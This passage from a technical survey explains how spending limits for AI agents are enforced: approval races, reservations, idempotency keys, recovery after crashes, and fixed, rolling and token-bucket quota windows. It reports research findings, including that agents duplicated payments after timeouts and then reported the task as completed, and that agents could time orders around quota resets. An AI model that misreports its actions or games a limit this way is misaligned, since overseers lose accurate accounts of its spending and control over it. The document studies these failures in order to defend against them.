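Peng and Wu prove that MasuGate meets the standard if the provider's declarations are complete. They order the requests in a sequence, placing each allowed request when its effect commits and each denied request when the system records the denial. Any other request that could change a fact used in the decision shares a label with the request being decided, so the lock prevents that change before this point in the sequence. The policy would therefore give the same decision there.

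### When a person has to approve

The gap between the check and the action is longest when a person has to approve the action. Suppose the team has spent 9 credits and the policy sends Alice's transfer to a manager. While the manager is deciding, Bob's transfer goes through and brings the total to 10. The manager then approves Alice's transfer based on the old total, even though the budget no longer has room for it. Peng and Wu call this a stale approval.

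If the system treats the approval as final, the team spends 11 credits. If it checks the budget again after the approval, it denies the transfer. This enforces the limit, but the manager's approval has no effect, and someone may have to sort out the purchase by hand. With a rolling 24-hour limit, the new check uses the current time, so it counts Bob's transfer and leaves out any spending more than 24 hours old.

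The system has to protect the credit while the manager decides, so that Alice's transfer can go through if approved. It can put the team's other transfers on hold until then, or it can reserve the credit for Alice and keep processing the others. With a reservation, the state authority denies Bob's transfer immediately because no credit is available. If the manager then rejects Alice's transfer, Bob's was denied unnecessarily. Long approval times and large reservations make this more likely, so an issuer may want reservations for pending approvals to expire.

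### What happened in MasuGate's experiments

Peng and Wu tested a Python prototype with PostgreSQL on a single computer and repeated most tests with five random seeds. They compared two versions of MasuGate, one that uses transactions and one that also makes reservations, with four alternatives. A naive program checked the policy and then acted without coordination. Another program used Cedar, a policy engine, but supplied the total on which Cedar based its decision. The third alternative used a global lock, and the fourth used a hand-written transaction.

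In the ten-credit race, the naive program and the one with Cedar allowed both transfers, while the other four methods allowed one. In a larger test, 256 requests drew on a budget with room for 50. The naive program allowed 79.4 on average and the one with Cedar 80.8, while the other four methods allowed exactly 50 every time. Cedar had no control over later changes to the total, so its result doesn't show a fault in its policy evaluation.

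Peng and Wu measured speed with 512 transfers from 32 clients, spread over 16 budgets that all had enough room. With no added delay, MasuGate's transactional version completed 88.9 transfers a second, about the same as the hand-written transaction at 88.8 and 13% fewer than the global lock. When each transfer took an extra 10 milliseconds inside the protected step, the global lock fell to 52.7 a second and MasuGate only to 86.4, while the hand-written transaction was about 7% faster than MasuGate. Separate locks are therefore faster than a global lock when the protected work takes time. Peng and Wu attribute the low overall speeds partly to Python and to writing audit records. They do not rely on their figures for the slowest requests, because unrelated stalls in the test program affected those figures.

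The first approval test ran one pending transfer alongside 16 unrelated transfers and one competing request for the same budget. Holding the global lock kept the budget available for the pending transfer but delayed all 16 unrelated transfers until the approval was decided. Both methods that released their locks and checked again let the competing request take the money. MasuGate's holds and reservations kept the budget available and let all 16 unrelated transfers proceed. With a hold, the competing request waited about a second before it was denied. With a reservation, it was denied before the approval was decided.

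A larger version used 64 clients and up to 64 teams. One transfer in ten needed an approval, which took one second. The table shows how many approvals lost their basis and what share of unrelated transfers finished within that second.

| Method | Approvals invalidated | Unrelated work done, 8 teams | 16 teams | 64 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global lock held throughout | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Global lock, then a new check | 100% | 100% | 89.5% | 13.9% |
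| MasuGate, then a new check | 100% | 100% | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| MasuGate with holds | 0% | 100% | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| MasuGate with reservations | 0% | 100% | 56.2% | 12.4% |

The invalidation rate was 100% because the test was designed to set competitors against the pending approvals, so it does not predict how often approvals would fail in practice. The low figures for 64 teams are a more practical concern, since even MasuGate with reservations finished only about an eighth of the unrelated work in time. Peng and Wu attribute this to queues in the prototype and coordination overhead in PostgreSQL.

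They also made five changes to the spending policy, such as adding a limit per agent and extending the period from a day to a week. These took 22 changed lines with either MasuGate or the hand-written transaction. With the hand-written transaction, all 22 were in the trusted code that moves money, whereas with MasuGate, 18 were in the policy and only 4 in trusted provider code. Five small edits are only a rough indication of the effort in a real system.

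The last experiment simulated purchasing. A script played the agents instead of a language model, so that Peng and Wu could control how often requests conflicted. In each run, 256 workflows chose an item, checked several policies, waited for simulated reasoning or approval, and placed an order. Half of the workflows used the same busy team and item. The busy team had room for one more order, and the busy user had room for two more workflows under a daily cost limit. Peng and Wu compared MasuGate with the Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent, using each product's own control for the daily cost.

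| System | Workflows completed | Of these, valid | Approvals preserved | Users, teams and items over a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 | 11.6 of 14.2 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 1.6 of 20.8 | 8, 8, 1 |
| MasuGate, transactions | 70.6 | 70.6 | 4.4 of 4.4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| MasuGate, reservations | 70.6 | 70.6 | 13.8 of 13.8 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first three columns are averages, and the last gives the worst result across the five runs. The row for Microsoft's toolkit is the most informative. The toolkit's cost control checks and charges the budget in one step, and no user exceeded the daily cost limit. The same setup checked the team budget and the stock before the delay and changed them afterwards, and both exceeded their limits. The difference therefore came from how the setup updated each total.

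Peng and Wu chose the workload and connected the rival products themselves, so the error rates may differ in other installations. All the protected effects were changes to one database. A bank or supplier outside that database cannot take part in its transactions, and Peng and Wu leave a protocol for actions involving outside parties to future work. An enforcer can still reserve the money before the action, but it then needs a rule for actions whose outcome it cannot confirm.

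### ERC-8312, a shared counter on a blockchain

Cryptocurrency developers face the same problem when an agent can spend through several independent programs. *ERC-8312* is a draft standard for Ethereum, a blockchain that runs shared programs called smart contracts. A developer who posts as blockbird proposed it on a public forum, where participants are still debating and revising it.

A blockchain processes transactions one at a time, so a contract that checks a limit and pays in the same transaction has no race condition. But an agent may spend part of its budget on a lending market and part on an exchange, and neither contract holds the overall total. In a discussion of the related proposal *ERC-8301*, blockbird says the limit always applies to a running total across everything the agent has done. *ERC-8312* would keep this total in one shared object, called a cursor, that every contract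 reads and updates. If an update relies on an outdated value, the contract reverts the transaction, cancelling all its effects.

A reference implementation of *ERC-8312* shows why the contracts have to write to a shared object. Suppose two actions of 100 each are subject to a total cap of 150. If each contract calculates past spending from public records before either payment settles, both actions pass and the total reaches 200 without any error. If each action must first reserve its amount on the shared cursor, the second would bring the reserved total to 200, so the contract reverts it. The developer recorded this failed transaction on a public test network, and another participant checked it and ran the accompanying tests.

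This implementation also led to three rules for reservations. Only the party that made a reservation may confirm or cancel it, because otherwise an outsider could cancel it and free the room held for money that an agent is about to spend. If an action fails, the counter must return the room reserved for it. The counter must also read the amount from the stored agreement, since an agent that reports its own amount could declare 1 and spend 100.

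In another demonstration, a simulated agent had moved 7,700 of a permitted 8,000 between investment funds when the system rejected a further move of 500.

In the proposal, the cursor records how much the agent has used, but it does not hold the money and cannot prevent a payment that bypasses it. An issuer who wants to enforce the limit must keep the money in a vault or use an account that can pay only through the cursor. The first public implementation is deliberately bypassable, because its author wanted to demonstrate only the interface.

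An issuer can also divide a budget into a tree of smaller budgets, for example 3 units for agent A and 7 for agent B. The contract stores a hash of the tree, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters an entry. To spend, an agent proves that its entry belongs to the tree, and the contract checks the spending against the entry's limit.

In the first design, a second hash covered the spending of all agents. One participant objected that every payment by agent A would change this hash and invalidate any proof agent B had already prepared, so B's payment would fail even though B had a separate budget. A global lock creates the same needless conflict. The participants agreed to store each agent's spending separately and calculate the hash only when needed. Separate entries protect the overall limit only if the agents' budgets add up to no more than that limit. If k sub-agents each received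 the full budget, they could spend k times the limit, so a later addition to *ERC-8312* keeps one total for a whole tree of sub-agents.

One reviewer pointed out that a stranger who could advance the cursor would use up an agent's budget without buying anything, so the draft now requires evidence of an authorized action. Another participant wanted each stage of a workflow to carry its own copy of the budget, but withdrew the idea after blockbird noted that two parallel branches could each spend the same remaining money. After a question about several blockchains, the cursor was restricted to one chain. An issuer who uses two must divide the budget between them in advance or rely on a separate way to synchronize the totals.

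The most substantial challenge is to separating counting from enforcing. *ERC-8226* (Rossi, Lo Buglio and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for agents that trade regulated assets. One co-author explained in the thread that its contracts check the limit, update the total and transfer the asset in a single step. If the transfer fails, so does the update, so the contracts need no reservation and the total cannot drift from actual spending. Blockbird conceded this advantage but replied that *ERC-8226* limits each grant separately, whereas a single cap across several grants and payment systems needs a shared counter. The combined step is safer when one contract controls every transfer, and *ERC-8312* is useful mainly when no single contract does.

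Another dispute concerns an optional "contested" status, which lets someone challenge an agent's use of its budget and blocks all further spending. If the person who must rule on the challenge never responds and the grant has no expiry date, the budget could stay frozen indefinitely. The draft also did not specify whether the agent could still confirm or cancel reservations made before the challenge. Blockbird accepted both criticisms and proposed a deadline for the ruling, after which anyone could reactivate the budget. In the meantime, the agent could confirm or cancel its open reservations.

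## Retries, crashes and actions whose outcome is unknown

When an agent sends a payment and gets no answer, the payment may have failed on the way, it may have gone through but the confirmation was lost, or it may still be in transit. The enforcer can't tell these cases apart, but it has to decide whether the agent may try again and whether the money counts against the limit.

### One approval, two payments

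*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who approves one transfer of $500. The issuer gives the agent a single-use token, a credential good for one transfer, and the transfer succeeds. The acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent requests the same transfer again. The issuer signs a second token, and the agent pays another $500.

An enforcer with a complete list of used tokens would still allow both payments. The list prevents reuse of the first token, but the second token has a new identifier that isn't on the list. The agent therefore used the user's approval twice, even though it used each token only once. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay. An agent that retries after a timeout can cause it without an attacker.

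The issuer therefore has to remember the approval itself. CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues built, represents an approval as

α = (σ, e, b).

Here σ identifies the action by its user, operation, full arguments and target, e is the event in which the user confirmed it, and b is the number of times the agent may perform it. The database accepts only one record for each pair (σ, e), so if the agent asks again, the issuer returns the existing record and adds nothing to the budget. Switching to another session or sub-agent makes no difference, because neither is part of the pair.

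A user who wants to send a second $500 confirms again, which creates a new e and a separate record. But if an interface asks again after a timeout, and the user agrees because the first payment seems to have failed, CapLease will also treat that answer as a second approval.

### From issued to committed

CapLease keeps a slot for each permitted use, and each slot passes through three states:

1. **Issued.** The approval is on record and the agent may use the slot. The issuer can still revoke it.
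2. **Prepared.** The enforcer has admitted the action. The change from issued to prepared is indivisible, like the reservations in the previous section, so only one of several simultaneous requests can succeed. The database records it before the enforcer contacts the payment system.
3. **Committed.** The payment system has returned a receipt, and the database has matched it to the slot.

When the slot becomes prepared, CapLease also computes a key,

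k = H(record identifier, slot number, tool),

where H is a hash function. The enforcer sends k with the payment. Engineers call k an idempotency key. A payment system that supports such keys stores each one with the result of the request, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result and does not pay a second time.

If the enforcer crashes while the slot is still issued, nothing has been sent and the agent can start normally. If the slot is committed, the payment is complete. If the slot is prepared, the crash could have happened before or after the payment, so the enforcer sends the request again with the same k. The payment system pays if the key is new and returns the old receipt if it has already paid.

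The protection amounts to a chain of inequalities for each approval:

payments made ≤ actions admitted ≤ slots issued ≤ b.

The rightmost link holds because the database keeps one record per approval and creates at most b slots for it. The middle link holds because a slot can become prepared only once. The leftmost link depends on the payment system. If that system ignores the key, the enforcer may resend a payment that already went through, turning one admitted action into two payments. The other two links would still hold, so CapLease would record only one use for the two payments.

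### What the CapLease experiments found

Xu and colleagues first measured how often agents repeat an action when they are unsure of its outcome. They gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments and credential changes, each under four kinds of uncertain outcome and with three random seeds. In 4,036 of the 10,152 runs, or 39.8%, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a delegation or restart. Every run contained an uncertain outcome by design, so the figures do not show how often agents repeat such actions in ordinary use. But repetition seems to be a normal reaction to uncertainty, since the rate was between 36% and 44% in all three families.

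An issuer that tracked only token identifiers rejected every reused token but signed a new one for every repeated request. CapLease blocked all the repeated requests. Four other published controls, including SUDP, which limits each grant to a single use, allowed a new credential in all 282 test workflows.

The remaining tests checked CapLease itself. In 7,896 tests with budgets of 1, 2, 5 or 10 uses, no approval exceeded its budget. All 1,128 legitimate configurations could use their budgets in full, so CapLease did not pass by refusing everything. In another 12,000 runs, Xu and colleagues killed and restarted processes at twelve different points. No crash led to an excess admission, and none led to a duplicate effect as long as the receiving system honoured the key. When it ignored the key, duplicates appeared, as the leftmost inequality predicts.

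CapLease also has to recognise when two differently written requests mean the same thing. If it misses a match, the agent can use one approval twice, and if it wrongly matches two different requests, it refuses legitimate work. Xu and colleagues tested 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs with different effects, drawn from 27 high-risk tools. Rules written for each tool cut the missed matches from 45 pairs (13.9%) to 3 (0.9%) and produced no false matches. However, someone has to write these rules for every tool, and an agent that retries often will eventually repeat a request in a form the rules miss.

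Xu and colleagues compare CapLease with a design they call a Server Ledger. CapLease gives the enforcer a signed statement of the approval's terms, while the Server Ledger gives it only a reference to the record and requires the server to validate each step. Both keep the same records and apply the same state changes. Across tests of reissued tokens, simultaneous use, stolen credentials, crashes, repeated confirmations and delegation, neither design allowed a violation for any of the 282 actions. The protection therefore comes from the stored record. The signed statement adds none, but it lets separate components inspect the approval's terms.

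Keeping the record adds little overhead. A full pass through the three states took 0.92 milliseconds on average, and the prototype handled 4,650 operations a second with eight workers.

### Why checking before a retry is not enough

An agent could also list recent payments before it retries, and pay again only if the first payment is missing. This works if the first payment has already gone through or has definitely failed, but *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that it does not work if the request is still on its way.

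After a timeout, a request may never take effect, or it may take effect after a delay δ. An agent that always completes the task in the first case must resend the request by some time T after the timeout. If a completed payment takes time λ to appear in the list, and δ is greater than T + λ, the agent sees no difference between the two cases before it resends. It therefore resends in the second case too, and the original request then takes effect as well.

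Waiting solves the problem only if the agent knows the longest possible delay. Li simulated six services, including billing, email and software deployment. When late requests always took effect after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the correct result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour succeeded in only 84%, and the average run took about 50 minutes.

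The full study covered 25,930 runs. Six leading models were told to perform every action exactly once. When an action succeeded but the acknowledgement was lost, they duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the original request was still in transit, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, and the best performer, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 25%. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so an enforcer that relied on the agent's account would undercount actions.

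Idempotency keys reduced duplicates far more than waiting did. In the original set-up, only billing and one social network accepted them. When Li changed the services so that every write that could create a duplicate accepted a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late retries that reused the original key created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent no key with the first attempt or changed the key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1".

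The model should therefore not choose the key, because a spending limit could then depend on how a key is labelled. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) showed GPT-5.6 Luna a timed-out operation, its valid key and a second, invalid key. The model retried correctly in 10 of 40 cases when the invalid key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". Two related models were right every time, and the test covered only four simulated software tasks.

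Software can compute the key instead. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) hashes the agent's identifier, the type of action, its contents and a rounded timestamp. If the time is rounded down to the hour, a payment sent at 9:59 and retried at 10:01 gets a new key, and the agent pays twice. Two intended payments of the same amount to the same person within the same hour share a key, so the payment system makes only one. CapLease avoids both errors because it derives the key from the stored approval and slot.

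Keys also expire. Resend, an email service, keeps them for 24 hours, and a retry after that may send a second email even with the right key. Liu and colleagues therefore accept a retry only if a key still protects the operation or there is proof that the first attempt has ended without effect and cannot take effect later. Only that proof would justify returning the money to the budget, because a key makes it safe to send the same payment again but does not show that the first payment failed.

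### Reserve, admit and reconcile

CapLease counts how often an agent uses an approval. To limit amounts of money, the state authority also has to decide when a payment whose outcome is unknown reduces the remaining budget. Schrock's Internet-Draft, which supplied the reservation procedure in the previous section, gives detailed rules for this.

The enforcer reserves the amount as before, under a single-use operation ID. The request also includes a fingerprint of the exact action, and the state authority records a deadline for starting the action.

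**Admit.** Just before contacting the supplier, the enforcer returns to the state authority, which checks the deadline and whether the issuer has revoked the grant. In one indivisible step, the authority marks the operation as started and moves the amount from "reserved" to "consumed". The enforcer sends the order only after that step.

The enforcer then reconciles the operation by recording it as executed or, if it cannot determine what happened, as indeterminate. Neither result changes the consumed amount, because the state authority has already charged it. After a crash, a recovery process closes the unfinished operations under the same rules.

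The state authority marks the operation as started before the enforcer sends anything. If the mark is missing after a crash and the deadline has passed, the order was never sent, and the state authority can safely return the money. It keeps the operation ID on file so that a delayed copy of the request cannot make a new reservation. If the mark is present, the order may or may not have been sent, so the money stays consumed.

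The deadline also fixes the weakness in Syed and Silaghi's library, where a suspended process could still act on an expired reservation. Under Schrock's rules, a process suspended before the admit step cannot proceed when it wakes, because its deadline has passed. If it was suspended after that step, the state authority has already charged its money and has not given it to anyone else.

The draft alone does not prevent the double $500 transfer. It blocks a repeated operation ID, but an agent that retries with a new ID can reserve another $500 for the same action if the budget has room. Both payments count toward the limit, so the total stays within it even though the user approved only one. Schrock says an organisation that wants each action to happen only once must add a separate check. CapLease's uniqueness rule is one such check.

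These rules have had little outside scrutiny, and the reference software's tests come from the team that wrote it. Schrock last revised the draft in September 2026, and it has no formal standing as a standard. The software implements the deadline and the early charge but does not yet repeat the revocation check at the admit step.

### A timeout worth $2,000

Consider again the agent that may spend $50,000 a week in orders of up to $2,000. It has placed 23 confirmed orders, worth $46,000, when the 24th times out. The state authority can release the $2,000 or keep it charged. Suppose that the agent then goes on ordering until no recorded room is left. The real total depends on what happened to the 24th order:

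| Rule | The 24th order went through | The 24th order never arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Release the $2,000 | $52,000 | $50,000 |
| Keep the $2,000 charged | $50,000 | $48,000 |

If the state authority releases the charge for the 24th order, the recorded total is $46,000 and the agent can place two more orders. If the agent places both and the 24th order did go through, the week's spending exceeds the limit by $2,000. If the state authority keeps the charge, the agent can place one more order, and at worst $2,000 of the limit goes unused.

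The two errors have different effects when timeouts repeat, even though they look equal in size. Suppose the supplier receives every order but a network fault blocks every reply. Under the release rule, the recorded total never rises above $46,000, so the agent can keep ordering without limit for as long as the fault lasts. Under the charging rule, the agent has to stop after the 25th order.

If the supplier honours idempotency keys, the enforcer can avoid both errors by resending the 24th order with the same key and under the same charge. The supplier either accepts the order for the first time or returns the original confirmation. Either way, it delivers once, the true total is $48,000, and the agent has $2,000 left to spend.

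### How AID-Guard settles an uncertain outcome

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) also counts an uncertain action against the quota. However, it can return the quota, even after the request has been sent, if the outside service that carries out the action confirms that the action did not happen and cannot happen later.

In their example, a user approves one reimbursement email with a fixed sender, recipient and attachment. The system checks the agent's authority against current records at three points, because the user may revoke the approval or an administrator may change a policy between checks.

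At the first checkpoint, the system ties the evaluated request to the agent's session. At the second, it uses up the user's confirmation if the policy requires one, reserves one quota unit, and issues a credential for this action alone. Repeating the request at this stage returns the same credential and reserves no additional quota. At the third checkpoint, the component that holds the email account's password claims the credential, and the system marks the reservation as in flight. Just before sending, a final check compares the request with the approved version. If the approval depends on a particular state of the provider's data, the system also has the provider enforce that condition.

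If no answer arrives, the quota unit still counts as used. The system first queries the provider to find out what happened. It may release the unit, or transfer it to one replacement request, only if there is certified evidence that nothing happened and a delivery fence, which makes the provider refuse the original request if it arrives late. Without the fence, the provider could correctly report that it has sent no email, the agent could send a replacement, and both emails could then go out.

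This requires the provider to give each request a stable identity, offer a way to cancel it permanently, report reliably whether it took effect, and keep that answer for the whole recovery period. If any of these is missing, AID-Guard neither retries the request nor releases the unit.

Tong and colleagues tried the method with Resend and with the test mode of Stripe, a payment company. All 210 trials of ordinary Stripe operations, repeats and conflicts ended as the researchers had specified beforehand. In 30 recovery trials, Stripe cancelled the first payment, rejected a later attempt to confirm it, and accepted one replacement. Ten trials with crashes and ten with Resend produced no duplicates either. In another 30 trials, the researchers sent a confirmation and a cancellation at the same moment. The cancellation took effect instead of the confirmation every time, so these trials did not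 test the case where the confirmation takes effect.

The AID-Guard paper also tests the system with individual protections removed. Without the final check, altered requests got through. Removing the single-use rule or the delivery fence caused no failures, because the provider's own keys and cancellation records caught the duplicates. These two protections therefore duplicate what a provider with such safeguards already does. AID-Guard does not attempt recovery if the provider lacks them.

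The prototype is slow. A normal action took a median of 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds without the controls. Recovery averaged 10 seconds when the action had gone through and 14.5 seconds when the system had to certify that it had not. Most of the added time went on repeated checks and saving records to disk, neither of which Tong and colleagues had optimised.

The strict approvals also stopped legitimate work. Of 48 harmless tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated office and banking environment, an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 without the controls and 20 with them. For Qwen3 Max, the numbers were 42 and 25. Most of the newly failed tasks involved the agent calling a permitted function with arguments that differed from the approved ones, and reserving quota did not cause the failures. In a later run, DeepSeek completed 12 tasks and Qwen 17 under the strict approvals, compared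 with 22 and 26 when approvals allowed some variation and up to three uses. These gains are only rough estimates because results vary a lot between runs, as the earlier strict results of 20 and 25 show.

### Quota locked by actions that never happened

In one of AID-Guard's tests, Tong and colleagues swapped the stored password profile after the third checkpoint had claimed the credential. The next check detected the swap and stopped the request before anything left the system. As a precaution, the quota unit still stayed charged and in flight until someone started a recovery.

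If one order in ten disappears before it reaches the supplier, and the state authority charges all of them, an average of $5,000 of the $50,000 weekly limit goes unused. If the supplier's system is down and 25 orders in a row time out, the agent uses up the week's limit without buying anything. An attacker who can block the connection could cause this deliberately. An enforcer can reduce the loss by pausing after two or three unknown outcomes, but the agent then stops work sooner.

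Raising the limit to make up for lost orders lets the agent spend more than intended in a week without failures. If an issuer who expects to lose $5,000 a week sets the limit at $55,000, the agent could spend the full $55,000 when no orders are lost.

Schrock accepts the loss as safer than letting the agent spend the same money twice. His draft is stricter about refunds than AID-Guard, allowing them only while the money is still marked as reserved. Once the enforcer starts sending an order, the $2,000 stays consumed, even if the supplier later proves that it never received the order.

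If the rules allow a refund but the provider offers no reliable way to check the outcome, a person may have to find out what happened. In Li's simulation, an operator who could see the true outcome answered questions after 15 minutes. When a service gave the leading models no way to check for themselves, they asked the operator in 87% of uncertain cases and created duplicates in 13%. When a service let them check but the action might still have been in transit, they created duplicates in about 30% of cases.

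## Quotas that renew with time

A limit of $50,000 a week needs a rule for what happens when the week ends. For a single task, the simplest rule is not to renew the limit. An agent with $3,000 to book one trip should stop at $3,000 whether the booking takes an hour or a month. If the limit renewed every week, an agent whose booking took more than a week could spend another $3,000.

Ongoing work has no such end point. An agent that restocks a warehouse would use up a lifetime limit of $50,000 in its first busy week. The issuer could instead grant $2.6 million for the year, but the agent could then spend it all on the first day. A weekly quota of $50,000 allows the same yearly total but spreads it over 52 weeks.

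MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions reference*, the documentation for a cryptocurrency wallet, describes both cumulative limits and quotas that renew. One permission lets another party transfer up to 50 USDC, a dollar-backed token, in total. Another limits how much they can transfer in each period, and the limit resets when a new period starts.

### Fixed windows and the burst at the reset

A fixed window divides time into periods of equal length W, starting at t₀. The state authority stores the number of the current window and the amount s spent in it. When a request for the amount a arrives at time t, it does the following in one indivisible step:

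```
k = floor((t - t0) / W)
if k > stored_window:
    stored_window = k
    s = 0
if s + a <= limit:
    s = s + a
    ALLOW
else:
    DENY
```

Suppose the week begins on Monday at midnight. The agent places 25 orders of $2,000 on Sunday at 23:55 and another 25 on Monday at 00:05. Each batch fits within its own week's quota, but the agent has spent $100,000 in ten minutes. It cannot spend more than that within a week, because a period shorter than W overlaps at most two windows.

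Whether this counts as overshoot depends on what the issuer meant. Madhira's limit of $50,000 "in aggregate within a week" could apply to each calendar week or to any seven consecutive days. For a finance department that budgets by calendar week, there is no overshoot, but for one that wanted to cap every seven-day period, the overshoot is $50,000.

Some software starts the window at the first request instead of at a fixed time. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the guide to the Python library `limits`, describes this variant and warns of bursts at the boundary. The agent can place one order to open the window, wait almost a week, and then spend $98,000 within minutes by placing 24 orders just before the window closes and 25 just after.

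The guide recommends adding a limit over a shorter period. With a daily limit of $10,000 alongside the weekly one, the agent can spend at most $20,000 around midnight. It can still spend as much as $80,000 in seven days, because a seven-day period that starts in the middle of a day touches eight calendar days.

### Rolling windows, exact and approximate

A rolling window always covers the last seven days. The state authority stores the time and amount of every order in that period. It allows a new order if the stored amounts plus the new one total no more than $50,000. It deletes entries once they are a week old.

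After 25 orders on Sunday at 23:55, the agent has to wait until the next Sunday at 23:55 to place another. The orders in any seven-day period can't exceed the limit, because when the state authority allowed the last one, the sum it checked included all the earlier ones.

However, a full log needs more storage as the number of orders grows. Orders of $2,000 need at most 25 entries, but orders of $5 could need 10,000. In *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, Desgats rejected a full log for this reason. He was building a limiter for Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, that had to work at very high volume.

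His alternative keeps only two totals, C for the current window and P for the previous one. If the current window began a time e ago, the estimate of recent use is

C + P × (W − e) / W.

The formula treats last week's spending as spread evenly over the week, so an equal share of it drops out of the estimate each hour. The state authority allows an order if the estimate plus the order's amount is within the limit.

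The two-counter rule prevents the burst at midnight. If the agent spends $50,000 on Sunday evening, the estimate at 00:05 on Monday is still about $49,975. The agent can place its next $2,000 order at about 06:43, and then one more every 6 hours and 43 minutes. By 17:17 the next Sunday it has placed 24 of these orders, which brings its total spending, including the first $50,000, to $98,000 in less than seven days. The rule therefore permits almost as much spending as the fixed window, but the agent needs most of a week to do it.

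The estimate can also be too high. If all of last week's $50,000 was spent at 09:00 on Monday, the full limit is available again by 10:00 this Monday under an exact rolling window. The two-counter estimate at that time is still $47,024, which leaves room for one order.

Desgats checked the method on 400 million web requests from 270,000 sources and found that it wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003% of them. That is weak evidence that the method would work for spending limits, because a few large orders a week are spread much less evenly over time than web traffic, and an agent can time its orders around the reset.

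*Even Better Rate Limiting* (2021), from the classroom software company ClassDojo, suggests using more counters over shorter intervals. With daily totals, the estimate is wrong for at most a day at a time, but a burst late on one day can still lead to a total of $98,000 within seven days. To prevent this, the state authority can count the oldest day in full until all of it is more than a week old. It then keeps eight daily totals and never underestimates the weekly total, although some of the quota becomes available again up to a day late.

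### The token bucket

A token bucket has a capacity B and a refill rate r. Each token is worth a dollar, an order for a dollars removes a tokens, and an order that needs more tokens than the bucket holds has to wait or fail. Refills beyond the capacity are lost. The state authority stores the current level b and the time u of the last update. At time t it first computes

b = min(B, b + r × (t − u)).

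Wroclawski (1997), in *Controlled-Load Network*, an internet standard for network traffic, states the resulting bound. Over any period of length T,

amount spent ≤ B + r × T.

The bucket holds at most B tokens at the start of a period of length T and gains at most r × T more at refill rate r, so the agent can spend at most B + r × T tokens in that period.

The obvious setting for the example is a bucket of $50,000 that refills at $50,000 a week, or about $298 an hour. With a full bucket, the agent can place 25 orders at once and then one more every 6 hours and 43 minutes. The upper bound for a week is $100,000, which is the full bucket plus a week's refill.

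To keep every seven-day period within $50,000, the issuer must choose B and r so that the capacity plus a week's refill equals $50,000. With a bucket of $10,000 and a refill of $40,000 a week, the agent can place five orders at once and then one every 8.4 hours. Allowing this burst lowers the agent's long-run spending limit by a fifth. A smaller bucket lowers it less, but the bucket must hold at least $2,000 for the agent to place a full-sized order.

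Desgats notes that the two settings are not always easy to tune. An issuer can also use two buckets at once. A small bucket with a fast refill limits the peak rate, and a large one with a slow refill limits the average. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter from intronetworks, shows this for network traffic.

The table gives the most an agent can spend in orders of $2,000.

| Rule | Stored state | In ten minutes | In seven days |
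|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | Window number, one total | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Rolling window | Time and amount of each recent order | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Two counters | Window number, two totals | $50,000 | $98,000 |
| Bucket of $50,000, refill $50,000 a week | Level, time of last update | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Bucket of $10,000, refill $40,000 a week | Level, time of last update | $10,000 | $50,000 |

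### An urgent purchase on a Friday

Legitimate demand is often uneven too. Suppose a factory's agent spends $20,000 every Tuesday at 10:00 and nothing on other days. One Friday at 10:00 a machine breaks, and the agent needs to place 20 orders for parts, totaling $40,000.

Under a fixed window, the agent can order $30,000 of parts on Friday and the rest when the new week begins on Monday. A rolling window also allows $30,000 on Friday, but the agent can't order the rest until Tuesday at 10:00, when the previous Tuesday's orders drop out. That leaves only $10,000 for the regular Tuesday purchase. The two-counter rule allows just $22,000 on Friday, because it still counts part of a purchase that is ten days old.

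The $50,000 bucket has refilled since Tuesday, so the agent can order everything at once. With the $10,000 bucket, it can place three orders immediately, but the last one doesn't go through until the following Thursday, even if the agent skips its regular purchase.

A strict limit on every seven-day period delays some legitimate work. A person can approve an exception, provided it expires. LiteLLM is a gateway that relays requests to language models, and its documentation page *Budgets, Rate Limits* describes a temporary budget increase with its own expiry time. The increase ends at that time, not at the next reset, so an administrator who wants it to last for one budget period has to enter the reset date as the expiry time.

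### When a week begins and ends

A quota that renews by calendar day or week needs a set time zone. According to *Budget Reset Times and Timezones*, LiteLLM's gateway resets budgets at midnight UTC unless the operator chooses another zone. In California, that is 16:00 or 17:00, depending on the season, so a daily quota renews during the working day and an agent can use two quotas in one afternoon.

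Daylight saving makes one week a year 167 hours long and another 169. Counting every week as 604,800 seconds keeps the weeks equal, but the local time of the reset then shifts when the clocks change. In New York, a quota that renews at 00:00 on Monday in summer renews at 23:00 on Sunday in winter. A quota that resets at a local time such as 01:30 could reset twice on the autumn night when that time occurs twice. Storing the next reset as a UTC time prevents this.

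The time should come from the state authority's clock, because an agent that supplied its own timestamp could date an order in next week's window. Even a trusted clock can jump forward, which would start a new window early or fill a token bucket. If several enforcers use separate clocks, differences between the clocks add more error.

The issuer also has to decide whether unused quota carries over. Under MetaMask's periodic transfer permission, any allowance left at the end of a period is forfeited. If the weekly $50,000 carried over without a cap, an agent that had been idle for nine weeks could spend $500,000 in the tenth. Even if only one week's quota can carry over, an agent that was idle last week can spend $100,000 just before the next reset and $50,000 just after it.

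### Orders that cross the reset

An order can be approved at 23:58 on Sunday and reach the supplier at 00:03 on Monday. It is safest to count it in the week it was approved, because that is when the state authority checks the limit and reserves the money. Wang reserves each payment in the daily, weekly and monthly totals in a single step.

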